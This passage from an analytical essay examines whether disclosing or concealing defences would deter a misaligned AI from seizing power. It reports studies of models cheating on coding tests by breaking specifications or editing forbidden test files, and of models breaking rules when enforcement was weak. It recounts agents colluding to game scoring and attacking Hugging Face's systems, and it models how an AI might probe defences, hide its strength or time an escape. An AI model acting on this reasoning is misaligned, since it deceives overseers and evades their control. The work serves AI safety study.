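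Even if they had been recorded perfectly, the figures would not measure whether anyone can deter an AI. The models were playing characters. No developer shut down a model because its fictional country lost, and winning did not help a model achieve any goal of its own. The p and v in the inequality therefore belonged to the fictional president. The rules also rewarded aggression, and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. War on the Rocks similarly comments that one of the paper's main hypotheses, about how training makes models escalate, is more informative about how language models behave in games than about nuclear crises between people.

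The games do show that such models can reason about threats. The models tracked whether opponents kept their word, predicted reactions and discussed credibility, which weakens the claim that an AI could not perceive a threat or weigh its consequences. The games also show that a model's words are poor evidence of what it will do. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At medium levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An AI that says it accepts its restrictions may likewise be sincere only while little is at stake.

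A better test would give a model a goal that it pursues outside a fictional scenario, a chance to break a rule to achieve it, and defences that vary in strength. If the model broke the rule less often when it had reason to expect failure, that would be evidence of deterrence. The result would still apply mainly to systems that researchers can safely test, and an AI that suspected a test might behave well for that reason alone.

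### Deterring the states that build AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, sounds like a way to deter AI systems but is aimed at governments. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. A government that expects this should hold back. The rivals threaten to destroy the AI, but the threat works the same way whether or not the AI knows about it.

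Critics object that rivals could not tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project advances gradually inside closed buildings, so a rival might strike too early or too late. Supporters reply that satellites and spies can follow the most advanced projects, which need enormous data centres and large staffs, and that rivals can begin with mild sabotage before they are sure. This is a good answer for projects that grow by adding computers, but a weaker one if a better algorithm suddenly makes existing computers much more useful, because satellites would see no change.

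If the threat works, it may prevent some dangerous AI systems from being built. If a government goes ahead anyway, the threat could unintentionally encourage its AI to try to escape early. A misaligned AI that expects foreign sabotage however well it behaves has a lower v, and so a reason to try even while its chances are still poor.

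## Which findings about hiding and revealing carry over to a misaligned AI?

Knowing about a strong defence may deter a misaligned AI that weighs its chances, but it may also help the AI get round that defence. Governments have faced the same problem when deciding whether to reveal their weapons, but scholars' findings from those cases rest on assumptions about the adversary that a misaligned AI may not fit. It may have read most public text, find countermeasures faster than any government, and exist in thousands of copies. It may need to succeed only once, and nobody can verify its goals.

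No experiment has tested the findings on an AI that was really trying to seize power, so most of the comparison is inference. Researchers have tested how AI systems respond to announced checks and penalties, but only for minor rule-breaking.

| Finding | What it assumes | Does this hold for a misaligned AI? | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown defences do not deter | The adversary acts on what it believes | Yes, if it compares outcomes | Experiments with mixed results |
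| Secrecy is better against a responsive adversary | Knowing about a defence helps to defeat it | More for detectors than for physical barriers | One related case |
| Doubt can deter | The adversary cannot find out safely | Only if it cannot probe | None |
| A display can show the effect and hide the mechanism | The adversary believes the display and cannot work out the rest | Less than for states | None |
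| Vague threats can trap their maker | Backing down and following through are both costly | Only for some threats | None |
| The strong may gain by seeming weak | The other side prepares less against a weak opponent | Yes, for people and for the AI | Models' words do not predict their acts |

### Do AI systems respond to announced checks?

The basic inequality implies that a defence cannot change an AI's decision if the AI has never heard of it. It is less certain that existing systems behave differently when they learn of a check.

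Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five AI models 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which its instructions forbade. In half of the 600 trials, the agent read that a human auditor would review every change it made. This lowered the odds of cheating by about 40 per cent, but the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

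The models differed a great deal. Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the auditor. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 per cent of trials without the announcement and 75 per cent with it, while the cheating rates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. In a later extension, Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 trials to 26, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. The comparisons between models are exploratory because Ozer and Nti did not plan them in advance.

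The announcement did not specify any consequences for cheating, so a model could have believed in the auditor and still expected to lose nothing. Another change worked much better. None of the seven models cheated in 280 trials when the instructions gave the specification priority over a contradictory test and made it acceptable to report the conflict. This may have raised the value of not cheating by making an honest failure acceptable. It may also have only cleared up a confusion, in which case the earlier cheating is weaker evidence about deterrence.

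Accurately telling an AI model that enforcement is weak can make it comply less than telling it nothing about enforcement. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified offer cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt contained only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt also described unlikely audits and a $2,400 fine, compliance fell to 34 per cent. With likely audits and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100 per cent. Five of the twelve models complied every time even under weak enforcement, and each figure comes from at most 25 trials.

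A company with weak checks therefore has reason to keep quiet about them. But if companies with strong checks advertise them, an AI may infer that a silent company's checks are weak, just as Milgrom's sceptical customer assumes the worst about a product when the seller withholds information.

News of actual enforcement had a large effect on some models. When Grok 4.1 Fast learned that another company had been fined, its compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8 to 92 per cent. In these simulations the company using the AI, not the AI itself, would have paid the fine. The results show that a model can weigh a penalty on its user's behalf. Such a penalty is easier to arrange than one the model itself would mind.

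### Attacking the check

An AI that learns of a check may attack the check itself. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test, in which a judge also examines how each solver reached its answer. OpenAI's version did not include this check. Nearly 700 agents then joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and most of those that joined at the peak were looking for information about the scoring.

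*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models agents' decision to attack. The agents attack only if they are confident enough that the check exists, because without a check they can just hand in their answers. The confidence they need is the danger they see in attacking, divided by that danger plus their power to alter the record the check relies on. If the danger is 1 and the power is 4, the required confidence is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If people protect the record and the power falls to 0.25, the required confidence rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent.

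Graber fitted the model to one incident after it happened, and the model does not explain the discoveries that made the attack possible. Still, the incident shows that an AI can believe a defence is real and respond with a worse attack. People would need to secure the systems that run a check before announcing it.

### A worked example of disclosure

Green and Long's case for concealing a unique capability carries over to a misaligned AI if the AI can easily respond to that capability. A defence against biological attack illustrates how easy the response would have to be.

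The AI values success at 1, failure at 0, and carrying on peacefully at v = 0.3, so it tries only if it believes its chance of success is above 0.3. If people keep the defence secret, the AI tries because it believes its chance is 0.5, when it is really 0.1. If people disclose the defence, the AI learns that its chance is 0.1 and holds back, unless it finds a way round the defence that raises its chance to 0.35.

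Let r be the probability that disclosure leads the AI to a way round. The chance of a successful attack is then

secrecy: 0.1

disclosure: 0.35 × r.

Disclosure is better if r is below 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29.

This counts only successful attacks as losses. A biological attack that fails to bring the AI to power could still kill a great many people. Let F be the harm from a failed attempt, as a fraction of the harm from a successful one. The expected harm is then

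secrecy: 0.1 + 0.9 × F

disclosure: r × (0.35 + 0.65 × F).

| Harm from a failed attempt (F) | Secrecy | Disclosure, if r = 0.4 | Disclosure is better if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.055 | 0.127 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.166 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.270 | 81% |

Harmful failures favour disclosure because the AI always tries when the defence is secret, and nine attempts in ten fail. F is negative when people gain from a failed attempt, which could happen if the attempt harmed nobody and revealed a misaligned AI while people could still shut it down. That is plausible for an attempt to break out of a well-guarded computer, but much less so for a biological attack.

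The value of the AI's peaceful option and the strength of the defence matter as much as r. If the peaceful option were worth 0.4 instead of 0.3, the AI would not try a way round that gave it a 0.35 chance, so disclosure would prevent every attempt. If the defence were secret, the AI would still try, because it would still put its chance at 0.5. If the peaceful option were worth 0.3 and the defence cut the AI's chance only to 0.32, disclosing the defence would not stop the AI and might help it plan.

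### How easily could an AI find a way round?

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos warn that AI developers already train their systems on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They call this "the analog of giving an adversary our war plans". A foreign government has to collect and analyse such documents, but an AI may have been trained on them before anyone suspects it.

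They also describe how cheap searching has become. A team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, whereas AI systems can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. If each search for a way round has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, r passes 0.29 after about 340 searches. Copies of the same model probably have many of the same ideas, though, so a thousand searches by copies may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But copies can also share whatever one of them finds. In the Hugging Face incident, about a dozen agents made the discoveries that hundreds of others used.

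The easy searches that Generous and colleagues describe are for problems where answers are also easy to check. An AI can test an attack on software by running it on a copy of the software, but testing a way round a city's disease defences takes laboratories, materials and people, and an experiment might give the AI away. In the worked example, if the AI is only partly sure that its way round works, its chance of success lies between 0.1 and 0.35, and exceeds 0.3 only if the AI is more than 80 per cent sure. An AI that can act only once has to reach that level of confidence without a trial.

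How much an adversary gains from learning about a defence also depends on the type of defence. An adversary that knows which signs a detector looks for can avoid them, whereas an air filter removes particles even if the attacker knows how it works. The Los Alamos warning is about detection, where it applies most strongly.

The nearest real case is the Paraphrase Project, in which, according to Microsoft, researchers showed that potentially harmful designs made with AI could get past an existing biosecurity screen. They worked with others to strengthen the screen, and also changed the usual approach to peer review. The project shows that friendly researchers can look for such gaps first, which lowers r. But people directed the work, so it isn't evidence that an AI would find one on its own.

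How much those researchers should publish depends on the field. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) observes that computer security specialists give the manufacturer perhaps 90 days to fix a flaw, then explain in detail how they found it. It says this would be bad practice in biosecurity, because people's bodies can't be patched as quickly as software.

### The case for open defences

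Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for widespread and visible defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI enormous power while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

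He thinks cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he believes would stop even measles from spreading. He concedes that a biological attack by an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks people need only a high probability that an attack would at least partially fail, because this would be "a strong deterrent" to an AI that already had a powerful position. Such an AI has a high v in the inequality, so even moderate defences could make it hold back.

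Buterin names three conditions for this to work:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The AI cannot hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
- The AI does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

Vitalik Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking because he expects tools for finding software flaws to be openly available, so developers could find the flaws before releasing their programs. If only an attacker had such a tool, the attacker would have the advantage. He also wants more effort to "armor the sheep", meaning to protect potential targets, and less to hunt attackers. Such defences do not threaten an AI that behaves, so showing them should not make the AI more afraid that people will strike first. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Closed Systems Threaten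 Privacy, Calls For Full-Stack Open Source* reports that he called for openness in biological monitoring as well in a later essay.

Buterin calls his arguments speculative. He does not compare publishing a defence with hiding it, so any conclusion about disclosure is an inference from what he wrote. The inference is fairly strong for most of his examples, because nobody could secretly fit air filters in every building. It is weaker for monitoring, where an attacker could benefit from knowing exactly what the sensors look for.

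Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan of attack by preparing for it. But he expects that power will be too concentrated by then and that no such rival will be close enough behind. The misaligned AI would be building the defences itself, and it could enthusiastically build all of them except those that would stop it. In the same discussion, Abram Demski adds that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. Lukas Finnveden thinks that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

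These objections count against secrecy as well as openness. If people keep a defence secret from the public, the AI that designed it still knows how to defeat it, and outside experts lose the chance to notice a deliberate weakness. Secrecy is useful only if people, or a separate AI they trust, can build the defence.

### Can doubt deter an AI?

The AI in the worked example ignored the possibility of a hidden defence, but a more careful AI would allow for one. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people have a defence they have not revealed. It then estimates its chance of success as 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is below 0.3, so it holds back. It would hold back whenever it thought a hidden defence was more than 50 per cent likely. This doubt would protect people even in areas where they had no defence, as it protected unarmed states in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

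Doubt about a defender's capabilities deters a state only if that state cannot easily learn the truth. An AI may be able to learn it from purchases, job advertisements and budgets, much as American analysts worked out Soviet naval plans from open sources. It may also have copies that can probe the defences, and if one copy makes a small attempt that nobody traces, the others can learn from the result at little risk. Doubt therefore works best against an AI that has only one chance and cannot rehearse, which is also the kind that people would most need to deter.

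Both doubt and certainty about when a defence will be ready can be dangerous. Suppose an AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and its peaceful option at 0.2, and puts its chance of success at 0.3 today and 0.4 next year. It waits, because trying next year is worth 0.4. If people now announce a defence that will cut next year's chance to 0.1, waiting is worth only the 0.2 of the peaceful option, so the AI tries today. In Debs and Monteiro's model, governments attack for the same reason when they expect a rival to become stronger.

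People could avoid this by revealing a defence only once it works. That is possible for a vaccine, but not for building works that take years. However, each improved building slightly lowers the AI's current chance of success, so a gradual programme is less provocative than a defence that starts working all at once.

### Showing that a defence works

As the Americans did with stealth aircraft, people could show what a defence does while hiding how it works, for example by publishing the result of a trial in which it stopped nine simulated attacks out of ten. In the worked example, suppose that full disclosure would give the AI a 40 per cent chance of finding a way round, and the result alone only 10 per cent. Suppose also that the AI believes the result with a probability of 80 per cent, and otherwise behaves as if it had heard nothing. The chance of a successful attack is then

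0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.053,

which is better than secrecy (0.1) or full disclosure (0.14). If the AI has only a 20 per cent chance of believing the result, the figure rises to 0.107, slightly worse than secrecy.

Developers routinely put AI systems in artificial situations to see how they behave, so an AI has good reason to suspect that any statement about defences is part of a test. Testers independent of the developers would probably be more convincing, though nobody has tried this. Publishing false results might work once, but later systems could read about the deception and distrust honest results too.

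An AI may also be better than a rival government at working out a capability's mechanism from its effect, and it can start from everything scientists have published on the subject. Even a general statement about what people most want to protect can help an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda about hostile actors who might attack American AI companies, notes that publicly naming assets as strategic could signal both their value and their vulnerability.

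Another option, which has no equivalent for states, is to publish information for people but keep it out of the AI's training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering training data can prevent models from learning dangerous information, for example about biological threats. Developers could presumably filter out descriptions of defences in the same way. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that it is hard to be sure of removing every instance of the targeted information from such large datasets. A model with internet access could also look the information up later. And because companies disclose little about their training data, people who publish a defence usually can't check whether a model has learned about it.

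Filtering also removes the deterrent, because a model that has never read about a defence cannot take it into account. To deter the model, developers would have to tell it separately that the defence exists. This is another form of partial disclosure, and it depends just as much on whether the model believes them.

### Would a vague threat trap its maker?

Sagan's commitment trap does not apply to a company that threatens to shut down an AI for trying to escape, because the company would want to shut it down even without having made the threat.

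The trap could return with larger threats. Suppose a company hints that it will switch off every copy of a widely used model if any copy tries to escape. If one copy tries, the company has to either disrupt the hospitals and businesses that may depend on the model by then, or let later systems learn that it backs down. A government's rivals also remember its broken promises, but an AI may have the whole record in its training data.

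The threat to punish every copy could also push well-behaved copies into joining the attempt. If a copy values its peaceful option at 0.3 but thinks there is an even chance that another copy will try to escape, that option is worth only 0.15 to it. It would then need just over a 15 per cent chance of success to join, instead of just over 30 per cent. Threatening to punish only the offender avoids this.

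Vagueness about the threshold may keep an AI well away from the line, but an AI that fears it has already crossed the line has little left to lose. According to Graber, agents in the Hugging Face incident that had read the shared messages thought of themselves as "poisoned" and believed that nothing could undo it. This belief did not come from a deliberate policy of ambiguity, and its effect on their later behaviour is hard to separate from other influences. The incident still suggests that developers should tell a system how to report a violation and return to normal work.

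*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. Developers could try to give them these values, but an agent that wants money may put its own interests before its user's, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. Making an AI easier to punish could therefore make it more dangerous. Defences that lower its chance of success do not have this drawback.

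### Who would gain by seeming weak?

In Slantchev's model, a strong state may act like a weak one so that its opponent prepares less. People and a misaligned AI could both have reason to do this.

People could leave what looks like an easy escape route and see which AI systems take it. If the route leads nowhere, a failed attempt does no harm and identifies a dangerous system, which is the case of a negative F in the worked example. But the trap doesn't deter any system while it stays secret. Later systems that read about such traps may suspect one behind every opportunity. That would deter them, but their good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how they would act if they were certain that nobody was watching.

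A misaligned AI's incentive to seem weak is probably stronger than any state's. If it shows that it could take over, people will restrict it or shut it down. A state may win concessions by proving its strength, but an AI that still depends on its developers has less to gain that way and more to lose. As in Slantchev's model, people cannot conclude that the AI is weak just because it has not shown strength.

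They cannot rely on what it says, either. In a separate part of their study, Ozer and Nti asked models about tempting shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming trials. Across the five models that cheated, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of cases and considered whether somebody would notice in 35 per cent. Only 30 per cent of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. These systems were trying to pass tests, and the study does not show that any of them was hiding its abilities for later.

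Hidden ability would be especially harmful in research on defences. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo doubts that enough employees would agree on what counted as suspicious, because a self-serving list can look like an honest difference of opinion. The check also cannot reveal a withheld idea that only the AI could think of.
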